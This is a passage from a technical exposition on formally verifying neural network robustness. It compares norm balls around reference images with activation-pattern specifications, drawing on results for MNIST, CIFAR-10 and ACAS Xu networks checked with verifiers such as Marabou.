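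If the classes are at least 2r apart, balls of radius r around their members can touch but not overlap, so local robustness at radius r never requires two different labels for the same input. Yang and colleagues used this to prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on such data. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An input less than r away from a member of class c is more than r away from all members of the other classes, so it is assigned to c. So a classifier can be robust on these datasets without losing the accuracy that is lost in certified training. However, the theorem requires the whole population of possible images to be separated, and measurements on a finite sample can only suggest that it is.

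For MNIST, half the smallest distance between training images of different classes is about 0.37. Balls of radius 0.3 around these images therefore don't overlap, but people still saw a new digit in 21% to 26% of the altered images at that radius. Both results can hold because the distance is measured only between images in the dataset. Many images that look like a 5 are not in MNIST, and some of them are much closer to a given 3 than any 5 in the dataset. Balls around images of different classes begin to overlap at half the distance between the classes, but smaller balls may already contain images of a second class.

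This distance also does not determine the best radius to train for. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the training radius with the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was less than a fifth of the radius derived from class separation, while on a two-dimensional dataset it was about twice the derived radius. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares variants of MNIST and finds that greater distances between classes tend to go with higher robust accuracy, but that some variants with equal distances differ in robust accuracy.

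### The argument against "data as specification"

The failure in the other direction, where members of one class lie too far apart for a ball to connect them, is the starting point for activation patterns. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, use the phrase "data as specification" for the practice of describing correct behaviour by balls around reference examples. Their case against it has the following steps:

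1. A proof of local robustness covers the inputs in one ball and no others.
2. A provable ball must stop short of the adversarial example nearest to its centre.
3. For a typical training image, that adversarial example is closer than unseen images of the same class are.
4. Therefore, proofs around the training images do not reach unseen images, even if a verifier completes all of them.

The first two steps follow from the definition of local robustness, so the argument depends on the distances. Geng and colleagues illustrate them with an MNIST test image of a 1. Its nearest training image, also a 1, is 0.5294 away, so at least one pixel differs by 135 of the 255 brightness steps. The same training image has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2, which the network classifies as an 8. Any ball around the training image in which robustness can be proved therefore has a radius below 0.2,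 less than half the distance to the test image.

They also ran the verifier Marabou on the ball of radius 0.2, with one query for each of the nine other digits and a limit of ten minutes per query. Marabou found counterexamples for three digits and ran out of time on the other six.

The distances between all pairs of MNIST images with the same label suggest that the test image is not an exception. In Geng and colleagues' plot, these distances typically lie between 0.99 and 1, the largest possible value. The norm partly explains these large distances. MNIST digits consist mostly of nearly black and nearly white pixels, so moving a thin stroke sideways by one pixel can produce a distance close to 1 without changing how the digit looks.

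A year later, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted directly and reported in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that balls of radius 0.2 cover none of the MNIST test images. This count depends only on distances, so even if a verifier proved local robustness for every ball, the proofs would apply to none of the test images.

Both papers use the largest radius in the verification competition for comparison, but they give different values for it. The 2023 paper gives 0.05 and refers to the 2021 contest. The 2024 paper gives 0.2 and cites a 2023 overview of the contest by Brix and colleagues, so the figures may refer to different years or benchmarks. For MNIST, 0.05 is better supported, because Geng and colleagues worked directly with the 2021 contest's MNIST instances. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because if the balls of radius 0.2 contain no test image, neither do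 the balls of radius 0.05 inside them.

Some networks have much larger provable radii, such as the one with 87% certified accuracy at ε = 0.4. Even 0.4 is too small to reach the test image at 0.5294, and balls of that radius already contain images that people see as other digits. Enlarging the balls further to reach such test images can work for at most one digit, because an image whose pixels are all 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every possible image. If a network were locally robust at radius 0.5 around both a 1 and a 7 that it classifies correctly, it would have to classify this uniform grey image as both.

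Part of the difficulty is that a ball grows equally in every direction, so the nearest counterexample limits it in all of them. In the two-neuron network, the ball around (0.5, 0.45) cannot grow beyond a radius of 0.15, where its upper right corner meets class B. The network also predicts A at (0.9, 0.1), with a comfortable margin of 1.0, but the ball excludes this point because it is 0.4 from the center. The ball covers 9% of the unit square, while class A occupies 76%.

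Geng and colleagues show the same effect in a network from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. They plotted the irregular region of inputs for which the correct advice is a weak left turn, and placed balls around three reference points in it. The nearest adversarial examples limited the size of the balls, which together covered 4.23% of the region.

### Proofs around the test input

Researchers who certify image classifiers usually centre a ball on each test image, as in the definition of certified accuracy, so every test image is automatically covered, at distance zero. Seen this way, the finding that balls around training images cover no test images rules out an approach that hardly anyone intended to use.

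The objection is stronger than it may look, because the same procedure can protect a network in use. Suppose an attacker alters a clean image by at most ε, and the network receives only the altered version. The clean image then lies within ε of the received one. If a verifier proves local robustness around the received image, the network must predict the same class for both, so the user can tell, without seeing the clean image, that the alteration has not changed the prediction.

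Certified accuracy also supports a statistical claim about unseen inputs. The CIFAR-10 network reached a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images. If new images come from the same source, the verifier should succeed on about 66% of them, with a standard error of roughly half a percentage point. This estimate does not require the new images to lie inside any verified ball.

However, the user has to run the verifier again for every new input, and each run may end undecided. The competition's average time limit for small image classifiers is 100 seconds, whereas a camera that delivers ten images per second would require ten proofs per second. A simple relaxation might be fast enough on a network trained for certification, but a search through many neuron states would not. The correct label of a new input is also unknown, so the proof can concern only the class that the network predicts,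 which may be wrong.

A finished proof also covers only small changes to one picture of a 1, and no collection of such proofs establishes a claim about 1s in general. The statistical estimate gives the share of future inputs on which a proof should succeed, but not which inputs those will be, so the objection does not answer this part of the argument against balls. An engineer who wants a guarantee before an input arrives needs a verified region that already contains it.

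### What a ball does well

Geng and colleagues themselves call balls a "fair and effective testbed" for robustness. One reason is that a ball is defined only in terms of inputs. An image belongs to it if the largest pixel difference from the reference image is within the radius. A verifier needs the network's weights for the proof, but a person can write the specification before the network is trained.

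The same ball can therefore be used with any number of networks. The competition can give several verifiers the same task, and an engineer can check whether retraining has made a network more robust around the same images. A region defined by hidden neurons is specific to one network and can change when the weights change.

A ball also has a plain meaning. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks can understand that no brightness value changes by more than two steps out of 255, and can judge whether that is a realistic disturbance. No equally simple rule describes all images of the digit 1. Geng and colleagues remark that writing a proper input specification by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the task, which agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' theorem about distances. They also point out that "similar" has no obvious formal definition, since it is unclear, for instance,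 whether an image counts as similar to a cropped copy of itself. A ball avoids this problem by making a smaller claim, which covers only the inputs within a set distance of a given image.

### The choice of norm and radius

The norm, as well as the radius, affects how much smaller the claim is. The Euclidean norm, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while L0 is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed.

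| Ball around a 28 × 28 grey image | Changes it permits |
|---|---|
| L-infinity, radius 0.05 | every pixel by up to 0.05 |
| L2, radius 1.4 | any changes whose squares add up to at most 1.96 |
| L0, radius 5 | any five pixels, each to any value |

The L2 ball in this table contains the whole L-infinity ball, since 784 changes of 0.05 have a Euclidean length of 1.4. It also contains images in which a single pixel has changed from black to white. The L0 and L-infinity balls each contain images that the other excludes, so a proof for one does not generally hold for the other. For example, a network may tolerate faint noise over the whole image but fail when a few pixels turn white.

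The meaning of an L0 radius also depends on whether it counts pixels or individual colour values. Each colour pixel has three values, so a radius of three pixels on CIFAR-10 lets nine values change. Some attack programs count the values separately, so their results do not apply directly to a specification that counts pixels.

A proof for an L0 ball must cover every choice of pixels to change. Each choice gives a box in which the chosen pixels range from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. There are too many of these boxes to check one at a time. According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a 28 × 28 image has 1.6 × 10^10 choices of four pixels, 2.4 × 10^12 of five and 3.2 × 10^14 of six.

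The verifier CoVerD checks larger sets of pixels instead of checking every set of four separately. If the prediction stays the same however 34 particular pixels vary, it also stays the same when any four of them vary. CoVerD therefore needs a collection of larger sets, called a covering, such that every possible set of four lies within at least one of them. For example, seven pixels form 21 pairs, and seven well-chosen triples include all of them.

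Larger sets mean fewer boxes but more failed proofs. For one MNIST image and network, CoVerD's fast relaxation succeeded on 94.05% of sampled boxes with 34 free pixels, but on only 65.85% of those with 41. CoVerD selected a covering of 292,561 sets with an average size of about 34, and split the sets on which the relaxation failed into smaller ones. The proof took 659,326 calls to the relaxation and 23.49 minutes on eight graphics processors.

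*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) also bounds many choices of pixels at once, using linear relaxation. Over an L-infinity ball, every pixel can lower the bound on the margin a little. Over an L0 ball of radius t, only t pixels can lower it, but each may use its full range, so the bound's minimum is its value at the reference image minus the t largest drops that single pixels can cause. If this minimum is not positive, *FocusBranch* splits the ball according to which pixels have changed and bounds each part separately.

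They tested eleven networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) on 100 images each, allowing up to 30 minutes per proof on a server with four graphics processors. The table gives the totals. The second column excludes misclassified images and those with a known counterexample.

| Pixels that may change | Cases left to prove | Proofs | Proofs as a share of all 1,100 cases |
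|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 85% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 76% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 58% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 33% |

Allowing more pixels to change exposes more counterexamples, which leaves fewer cases to prove. The proof rate among those cases also falls, from 100% at three pixels to 57% at six. Some of the networks were trained to resist few-pixel attacks, so ordinary networks may do worse. On two other networks, a larger one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues attempted proofs only for three-pixel changes, using ten images per network.

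Six pixels is also well below the 20 that turned a 3 into a 5 in Tramèr and colleagues' example, so these balls are less likely than the L-infinity balls of radius 0.4 to contain an image of a different digit. But they are no better at covering unseen examples, since two people's handwritten 1s normally differ in far more than six pixels.

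## Activation patterns and the regions they define

Two handwritten 1s can differ in hundreds of pixels and still put many of a network's hidden neurons in the same state. An activation pattern describes a set of inputs by requiring some neurons to be active and others to be inactive, while leaving the rest free. The literature often abbreviates it to NAP, for neural activation pattern.

### Patterns and followers

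Geng and colleagues write a pattern as a pair P = (A, D), where A and D are sets of neurons with no member in common. An input x follows P if every neuron in A is active on x and every neuron in D is inactive on x. The pattern region is the set of all inputs that follow the pattern:

R(P) = {x : all neurons in A are active on x and all neurons in D are inactive on x}.

The definition contains no reference input, distance or radius. Checking whether an image belongs to the region requires running the network on it and reading the neurons' states, which takes about as long as an ordinary prediction.

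A network with n hidden neurons has 3^n possible patterns, since each neuron can be in A, in D or in neither. Of these, 2^n are complete patterns, which leave no neuron free. Every input follows exactly one complete pattern, along with every pattern formed by dropping requirements from that pattern. In the two-neuron network, the complete pattern of (0.5, 0.45) is "a active, b inactive", so this input also follows "a active", "b inactive" and the empty pattern, which all inputs follow.

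Dropping a requirement makes a pattern coarser, and adding one makes it finer. The coarser pattern's region is at least as large as the finer one's. The two regions are equal if the extra requirement follows from the others. For example, if a neuron has zero bias and its only active predecessor feeds it through a positive weight, the neuron must be active, so requiring it to be active excludes no further inputs.

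### Convex pieces and their unions

A complete pattern selects one linear piece of the network, such as one of the four triangles in the two-neuron example. When the states of all earlier neurons are fixed, the value entering a neuron is a linear function of the inputs, so requiring that neuron to be active or inactive restricts the inputs to one side of a flat boundary.

The resulting region is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves this for every complete pattern. According to a theorem in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019), an incomplete pattern also has a convex region if, for every neuron it names, it also names every hidden neuron that feeds into that neuron. The pattern "b inactive" meets this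 condition because only the inputs feed into b. Its region is the convex half of the square where x1 + x2 ≤ 1, made up of two of the four triangles.

When a pattern fixes the state of a neuron in a later layer but leaves earlier neurons free, its region is a union of convex pieces and may not itself be convex. Each combination of states that the free earlier neurons can take gives one piece, so k such neurons can give up to 2^k pieces.

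The example shows this if we add a neuron c = ReLU(a − b + 0.2) in a second hidden layer. This neuron is active exactly where the network predicts A, so its active region covers 76% of the square and includes parts of all four triangles. The points (0.2, 0.9) and (1, 0.5) are in the region, but their midpoint, (0.6, 0.7), is not.

The pattern "c active" describes class A perfectly, but only because it restates the prediction. Gopinath and colleagues warn that patterns from layers too close to the output can be uninteresting for this reason. If a pattern instead fixes every neuron from the input onwards, very few examples may follow it.

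### How many patterns occur

Some of the 2^n complete patterns may not occur for any input. For example, in a network with one input x and two neurons, ReLU(x − 0.3) and ReLU(x − 0.6), the second neuron is never active when the first is inactive, so only three of the four complete patterns occur.

Hanin and Rolnick studied how many complete patterns occur in larger networks. Along a straight line through the input space, the complete pattern changes only where some neuron switches state. If the value entering each neuron crosses zero only a few times, the number of patterns along the line grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

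Their main theorem extends this reasoning to more dimensions. It applies to networks with random weights and biases, under conditions that limit how steeply the neurons' values change and how tightly the biases cluster. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d, the average number of patterns per unit of volume in a sufficiently large cube is at most

(T · N)^d / d!,

where T is a constant that depends on those conditions. The number of layers does not appear in the formula, although the largest number of patterns that a network can have grows exponentially with depth.

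Hanin and Rolnick then counted patterns in trained networks. One had three layers of 32 neurons, 96 in total, which gives 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28, conceivable complete patterns. The predicted number in a plane is only 96²/2 = 4,608. They trained this network to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task on which extra regions should help. The count began near 4,608 and changed by only a small factor during training. In a network of the same size trained on MNIST, lines through the origin and an image of a digit each crossed about 96 regions, as predicted.

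These counts are for lines and planes, whereas MNIST images have 784 dimensions. For 784 inputs, 1,024 neurons and T = 1, the bound is larger than 2^1024, the number of possible patterns, so it rules nothing out. Even a single layer of 1,024 neurons with typical weights divides the 784-dimensional space into nearly 2^1024 regions, though some may contain no valid images. The experiments are good evidence that few patterns occur on a line or plane through the input space, but they do not show that a verifier would have few patterns to check in a full-dimensional region.

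The number of examples that share a pattern matters more for a specification. For an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons, Gopinath and colleagues started from the complete pattern of a single image and removed requirements as long as the verifier Reluplex could still prove the prediction. For one image of a 9, the final pattern still fixed all 100 neurons, and only one image matched it. For another 9, the pattern fixed the first nine layers, and ten images matched it. For a 6, the pattern fixed only the first layer and one neuron in the second, and 3,904 images matched it.

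### Pattern regions compared with balls

The two-neuron network is small enough to compare the areas of its pattern regions with those of balls. The margin is at least 0.2 wherever b is inactive, so the network predicts A throughout the "b inactive" region, which contains the "a active, b inactive" region. For the balls, the table gives the upper limit on the radius that keeps the ball out of class B.

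| Region where the network provably predicts A | Share of the unit square |
|---|---|
| Ball around (0.5, 0.45), radius up to 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Pattern "a active, b inactive" | 0.25 |
| Ball around (0.6, 0.3), radius up to 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Pattern "b inactive" | 0.50 |
| Ball around (0.5, 0), radius up to 0.6, the part inside the square | 0.60 |

All three centres follow both patterns, so neither kind of region is always larger. The size of a ball depends heavily on its centre because the ball can extend only as far as the nearest counterexample. A pattern region ends where one of the named neurons switches state, which can be far from any change of class. For example, the region of "b inactive" ends at the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1, where the margin is still at least 0.2.

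For images, a region's area is a poor measure of its usefulness, because almost all combinations of pixel values look like noise. Coverage, the share of a class's examples that follow the pattern meant for that class, is more informative.

### Property inference

The use of activation patterns as specifications comes from property inference, a technique for finding unwritten rules that a program follows. Gopinath and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2019. They began with a desired output, such as a particular predicted class, and looked for a condition on the neurons that guarantees it. They compared activation patterns to the paths through an ordinary program, where each path corresponds to one series of yes-or-no branches.

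Their cheaper method uses decision trees, a standard kind of classifier that sorts examples by a series of simple tests:

1. Run the network on many examples. For each one, record the states of all neurons in a chosen layer and the class that the network predicts.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the class from the states. Each test in the tree concerns the state of one neuron.
3. Turn each path through the tree into an activation pattern. Discard the pattern if any of the examples that follow it belongs to a different predicted class.
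4. Sort the remaining patterns by their number of followers and pass them to a verifier.

Suppose the two-neuron network classifies the examples (0.5, 0.45), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5) as A, and (0.9, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.9) as B. A single test on b separates the two classes, so the tree yields two rules: inputs with b inactive belong to A, and inputs with b active belong to B. A verifier can prove the rule for A. It can refute the rule for B with the input (0.7, 0.4), on which b is active but the margin is 0.4. Both rules fit all five examples, so the verifier is needed to determine which one holds for all inputs.

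If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method adds requirements to the pattern. It first fixes every other neuron in the layer that has the same state on all known inputs that follow the pattern. If the verifier cannot prove this version either, the method fixes the whole layer to its states on a single example. If that also fails, the method discards the pattern.

Gopinath and colleagues tested the method on an ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 neurons, using 384,221 labelled inputs. Learning the trees for all layers took about four and a half minutes. The fifth layer gave 834 patterns for the advice "clear of conflict", and 109,417 inputs followed a single one of these patterns. Reluplex proved a version of that pattern within five minutes, but only after two rounds of added requirements, so the proof applies to a narrower pattern than the one the tree had found.

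A pattern can also split a difficult proof into two easier ones. To prove that every input in a box leads to a certain output, one can prove that every input in the box follows the pattern, and then that every input following the pattern leads to that output. The first proof needs only the layers up to the pattern. For one ACAS Xu specification, this reduced the proof time from 31 minutes to seven. Reluplex had failed to prove a second specification directly within a 12-hour limit. No single pattern covered all the known inputs in its box, so Gopinath and colleagues divided the work into many parallel checks. The longest took two hours and ten minutes, though the total computation time was greater.

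### Prophecy

The 2019 prototype required users to edit its code and call the verifier themselves. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe an automated version that finds rules and passes them to the verifier Marabou. Besides activation patterns, it supports rules with thresholds, such as "this neuron's value is at most 5.02". Its uses include repairing networks and monitoring them while they run.

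They demonstrate the tool on an MNIST network whose last two layers have 32 and ten neurons. An activation pattern for the digit 2 fixes 15 neurons in the 32-neuron layer. Of the test images that followed this pattern, the network correctly classified 94.66% as 2s, but only 18.44% of all correctly classified 2s followed it. Marabou proved that the network never classifies the pattern-following inputs it checked as any digit from 4 to 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

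A threshold rule for the digit 5 did much better. All the images that satisfied it were correctly classified 5s, and it covered 78.18% of such images in the test set. Marabou completed the proof in 15 seconds. However, the rule uses the layer with ten neurons, one for each digit, and this layer appears to hold the class scores themselves. The rule requires the value for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on the values for the other nine digits. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6, so the rule already guarantees that the value for 5 is higher than the values for those eight digits, and only the comparison with 9 is left to prove. The neuron c in the earlier example had the same problem.

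The proofs also cover less than the rules. Marabou checks only inputs whose pixels and layer values lie between the smallest and largest values found among the known inputs that satisfy the rule. All inputs in this box satisfy the rule, but some outside it may too. If the proof fails, the tool narrows the range of layer values and then the range of pixels, if necessary until only one example remains. A successful run can therefore prove anything from a broad rule to the prediction for one image, depending on the step at which it succeeded.

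Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. They had CLIP choose between "car" and "truck", and looked for rules that distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes. The best rule for correct answers covered 92.33% of the correctly classified training images. In the test set, 66.99% of the images that satisfied the rule were correctly classified. The published recall figures imply that CLIP was right on 100 of the 149 test images, or 67.1%, so the rule did no better than choosing images at random. The experiment involved no proofs. It shows that the tool can process a large model, but gives no evidence that the tool finds useful patterns there.

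### Finding one pattern for a class

A decision tree can produce hundreds of patterns for a single class. Geng and colleagues instead looked for one pattern that most members of a class follow, and allowed it to include neurons from any layer. Their algorithm takes the training examples of the class and an agreement threshold δ:

1. Set a counter to zero for each hidden neuron.
2. Run the network on every training example of the class, and add one to the counter of each neuron that is active.
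3. Divide each counter by the number of examples, which gives the share of examples on which the neuron is active.
4. Require the neuron to be active if this share is at least δ, and inactive if the share is at most 1 − δ. Leave all other neurons free.

The threshold must be above 0.5. Otherwise a neuron that is active on half of the examples would have to be both active and inactive.

The algorithm runs the network once per example and makes no calls to a verifier. It is simpler than learning a decision tree but uses less information. Tree learning compares examples from different classes to find neurons that separate them, whereas the counting algorithm uses examples from only one class at a time, so members of other classes may also follow the resulting pattern.

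Geng and colleagues illustrate the method with a six-neuron network that sorts points in a plane into green and red. The ten red points produce three different complete patterns, with + for active and − for inactive:

| Number of red points | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 2 | − | + | − | − | + | − |
| 1 | + | + | − | − | + | + |

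At δ = 1, the class pattern fixes neurons 2 to 5, on which all ten points agree. (The published pattern mistakenly swaps the states of neurons 4 and 5.) At δ = 0.9, neuron 6 must also be inactive, and nine points follow the pattern. At δ = 0.8, neuron 1 must also be active, and only seven points follow the pattern, because two points have neuron 1 inactive and a third has neuron 6 active.

The example shows why "relaxing factor", Geng and colleagues' name for δ, is easy to misread. Lowering δ relaxes the agreement needed to include a neuron, so more neurons enter the pattern. The pattern becomes finer and its region shrinks or stays the same. The class pattern is coarsest at δ = 1. In slides for the paper, Geng and colleagues say that many members of the class may not follow the pattern when δ is low, while members of other classes may also follow it when δ is high.

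### Coverage on MNIST

Geng and colleagues extracted a pattern for each digit from the MNIST training images and counted how many of the 10,000 test images followed each one. The table totals their results over the ten digits. The last column counts an image once for each pattern it follows that belongs to a different digit.

| Threshold δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Coverage | Images that follow another digit's pattern |
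|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 7.8% | 0 |

An earlier preprint by Geng and colleagues labels the same rows 0.00, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, which are the values of 1 − δ.

The 84% coverage reported in the paper's abstract is for the digit 1 alone, whose pattern at δ = 0.99 has 959 followers among 1,135 test images. This is the highest coverage of the ten digits at that threshold, and the lowest is 71.5%, for the digit 8. The average is 78.2%, far above the 0% coverage of balls of radius 0.2 around training images.

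Lowering δ from 1 to 0.99 removes almost nine tenths of the images from other digits, but also removes about a fifth of the images from the right one. Below 0.99, coverage falls steeply and few images from other digits are left to exclude. Some of the images that follow another digit's pattern are also hard for people to classify. Geng and colleagues show several whose official labels they consider wrong.

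The patterns of different digits mostly involve the same neurons. At δ = 0.99, between 76% and 91% of the neurons in one digit's pattern also appear in any other digit's pattern, though the required states may differ. In 2024, Geng and colleagues wrote that such patterns contain many redundant neurons.

All the figures above come from a simple task. On CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs and reported that no pattern exists at δ = 1, presumably because no neuron had the same state on every training image of a class, which would leave only the empty pattern. They used thresholds of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 instead.

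### Agreement by neuron and by pattern

Geng and colleagues define a pattern as δ-relaxed for a class if at least a share δ of the class's training examples follows the whole pattern. By this definition, a pattern at δ = 0.99 should cover at least 99% of those examples. Their algorithm, which they call approximate in a footnote, applies δ to each neuron separately, so coverage of the whole pattern can be lower, as with the 78.2% here.

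The definition and the algorithm agree at δ = 1, where every training example follows the pattern by construction. Test coverage at this threshold is 97.5%, so unfamiliar images probably account for only a small part of the drop to 78.2%. Below 1, a pattern can fall short of the definition. At δ = 0.8, for example, only 70% of the red points follow the pattern. More than one pattern can also satisfy the definition, and the empty pattern does so for every δ because all examples follow it.

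Each requirement in a pattern at δ = 0.99 can fail on up to 1% of the training examples. If the pattern has k requirements and they all fail on different examples, its coverage could be as low as 1 − 0.01·k, which reaches zero at 100 requirements.

Suppose that a pattern has 745 requirements, which is about three quarters of the neurons in a network with four layers of 256. If each requirement failed on 1% of the examples, independently of the others, coverage would be

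0.99^745 ≈ 0.0006,

or about 0.06%. The measured coverage is more than a thousand times higher. For independent failures to give 78.2%, each requirement would have to fail on only about 0.03% of the examples.

Two explanations are possible, and both may be true. Many neurons may have the same state on nearly all examples of a class, well above the required 99%. Different neurons may also fail on the same images, since an unusually drawn digit can put dozens of neurons in the wrong state and still count as only one image lost.

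In either case, one cannot infer coverage from δ. Finding a pattern that 95% of a class follows requires extracting patterns at several thresholds and counting the inputs that follow each one. For the MNIST patterns, the threshold for 95% coverage lies between 0.99 and 1.

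## Proving properties of an activation pattern

The coverage figures for MNIST measure how many test images follow a class pattern. A pattern region also contains infinitely many other inputs, and the network might misclassify some of them. Geng and colleagues therefore defined three properties that a class pattern should have, and used the verifier Marabou to check them.

### Three properties

Let P_c be the class pattern of class c. Pattern robustness, which the literature calls NAP robustness, means that the network predicts c for every input that follows P_c:

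for every x in R(P_c), and every class k other than c: N(x)_c − N(x)_k > 0.

This is the local robustness formula with the pattern region in place of the ball. It contains no reference input, so one proof covers every input that follows the pattern, including unseen images.

Augmented robustness makes the same demand only within a ball around a reference input x0, where c is the class that the network predicts at x0:

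for every x in R(P_c) with ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε, and every class k other than c: N(x)_c − N(x)_k > 0.

Non-overlap, or non-ambiguity in the literature, means that no input follows the patterns of two different classes:

R(P_c) ∩ R(P_k) = ∅ for all classes c and k with c ≠ k.

Pattern robustness is the strongest of the three properties, and it implies augmented robustness in every ball. If it holds for two classes, their regions cannot overlap, because the network would have to predict both classes for any input in the overlap. The reverse doesn't hold, since two regions can be disjoint and still contain misclassified inputs.

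Augmented robustness can be very weak. Unless two classes tie for the highest score at x0, some tiny ball around x0 is robust without any pattern, and it stays robust when a pattern is added. Geng and colleagues (2024) accept a pattern as a specification if it has either kind of robustness, and note that shrinking the ball can always achieve the augmented kind. A report that a pattern has passed verification therefore means little unless it gives the radius. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a ball of radius 1 around any image contains all possible images, and augmented robustness at ε = 1 is the same as pattern robustness for all images.

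### Encoding a pattern in a verifier

Marabou represents each ReLU neuron by its input u and its output v, linked by the constraint v = max(u, 0). For every neuron that the pattern names, simpler constraints replace this link:

| Required state | Constraints that replace v = max(u, 0) |
|---|---|
| active | v = u and u ≥ 0 |
| inactive | v = 0 and u ≤ 0 |

These constraints are linear, so the verifier never has to split on the neuron. Free neurons keep their original constraint. Geng and colleagues made the replacements before starting Marabou, which can simplify neurons in a similar way but does not let the user control when.

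Checking pattern robustness also requires the negated output condition, that the margin of c over some rival class k is zero or less. The property holds if no input satisfies all the constraints, as Geng and colleagues explain in their slides. With ten digits, each pattern takes nine queries, one for each rival.

A query about non-overlap imposes two patterns, with no output condition, to check whether any input satisfies both. If one pattern requires a neuron to be active and the other requires it to be inactive, no input can satisfy both, and the verifier doesn't need to run.

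The constraint u ≥ 0 also admits u = 0, where the neuron is inactive by definition. Proofs remain valid because they cover slightly more than the pattern region, but the constraint can produce a false overlap between patterns. In an example from Geng and colleagues, a small network has two inputs. One pattern requires a neuron that receives 0.1·x1 − 0.6·x2 to be active, and another requires a neuron that receives 4.2·x1 − 4.2·x2 to be inactive. For inputs between 0 and 0.3, the encoded constraints amount to x1 ≥ 6·x2 and x1 ≤ x2, which only the point (0, 0) satisfies. The first neuron receives exactly zero there and is inactive, so the patterns do not overlap even though the query has a solution.

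The pattern "a active, b inactive" fixes both neurons of the two-neuron network from the earlier sections. To check whether all its followers belong to class A, the verifier minimises

s = x1 − x2 + 0.2

subject to x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and both inputs lying between 0 and 1. This is a single linear program, meaning a linear function to minimise under linear constraints. The minimum is 0.2, which s reaches wherever x1 = x2 ≤ 0.5. It is positive, so the pattern is robust.

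A pattern can also make a property provable in a ball that is not robust by itself. The ball of radius 0.3 around (0.5, 0.45) contains the point (0.8, 0.75), where s = 0.05 − 0.55 + 0.2 = −0.3. Requiring b to be inactive excludes this point and every other point where x1 + x2 > 1. In the rest of the ball, b = 0 and a is at least 0, so s is at least 0.2 and augmented robustness holds.

The proof covers about 58% of the ball's area. The largest robust ball around the same point has a radius of 0.15. The full ball has twice that radius and four times the area, but the part the proof covers is only 2.3 times as large as the robust ball.

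### Whether a pattern makes proofs tractable

Geng and colleagues write that adding a pattern is "likely to make verification tasks effortless" by narrowing the search. How much it helps in general depends on the neurons that the pattern leaves free.

| Neurons left free | What the verifier may have to solve for each rival class |
|---|---|
| none | one linear program |
| k | up to 2^k linear programs |
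| all | the original problem, with no help from the pattern |

Class patterns leave many neurons free. Geng and colleagues (2024) report that the pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 fixes 745 of the 1,024 neurons in an MNIST network. The other 279 could have up to 2^279 (about 10^84) combinations of active and inactive states.

Fixing a large share of the neurons does not remove the exponential worst case either. Suppose we add neurons to the network that encodes a 3-SAT puzzle until they make up 99% of the total, and that the added neurons are always active and have no effect on the output. A pattern could fix all of them without making the puzzle any easier to solve.

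Trained networks may behave much better than this. The requirements shrink the region, which can tighten the bounds on the free neurons and make some of them stable. A requirement in a later layer helps less if the neurons before it are free. For example, the pattern "c active" from the previous section allows all four combinations of a and b.

A branch-and-bound verifier imposes the same constraints when it splits on a neuron. The splits along any branch of its search tree therefore form an activation pattern, and Geng and colleagues describe patterns as lying on branches of such a tree. The verifier has to check every branch to prove local robustness, but only one to prove a property of a pattern. A pattern with 745 requirements is one of up to 2^745 branches at that depth.

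Part of the gain therefore comes from covering fewer inputs. In the two-neuron network, the ball of radius 0.3 splits into a branch with b inactive, where the network always predicts A, and a branch with b active, which contains all the counterexamples. Requiring b to be inactive discards the second branch. The result is not a faster proof of local robustness in the ball, because local robustness is false there.

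Proving a property only for inputs that match a class pattern answers a smaller question. This can still be the right question, because those inputs include many real members of the class, whereas the branches of an ordinary search have no significance outside the proof. But proof times with and without a pattern are not comparable, because the pattern narrows what is being proved.

One could measure the effect of patterns on speed alone by adding them to balls that are already provable and comparing the running times. The published experiments do not allow this comparison because they mostly concern balls with known counterexamples, and Geng and colleagues report only whether Marabou finished within the time limit.

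### A proof for the digit 1

The MNIST experiments used two fully connected networks from the 2021 verification competition, one with four hidden layers and one with six. Each layer has 256 neurons. The time limit for each Marabou query was ten minutes.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues repeated their queries about the training image of a 1 that has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2. They ran these queries on the four-layer network, now with the class pattern for 1. The first row of the table gives the earlier result without a pattern.

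| Region | Rivals ruled out | Rivals with a counterexample | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Same ball, pattern at δ = 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Same ball, pattern at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball of radius 1, pattern at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

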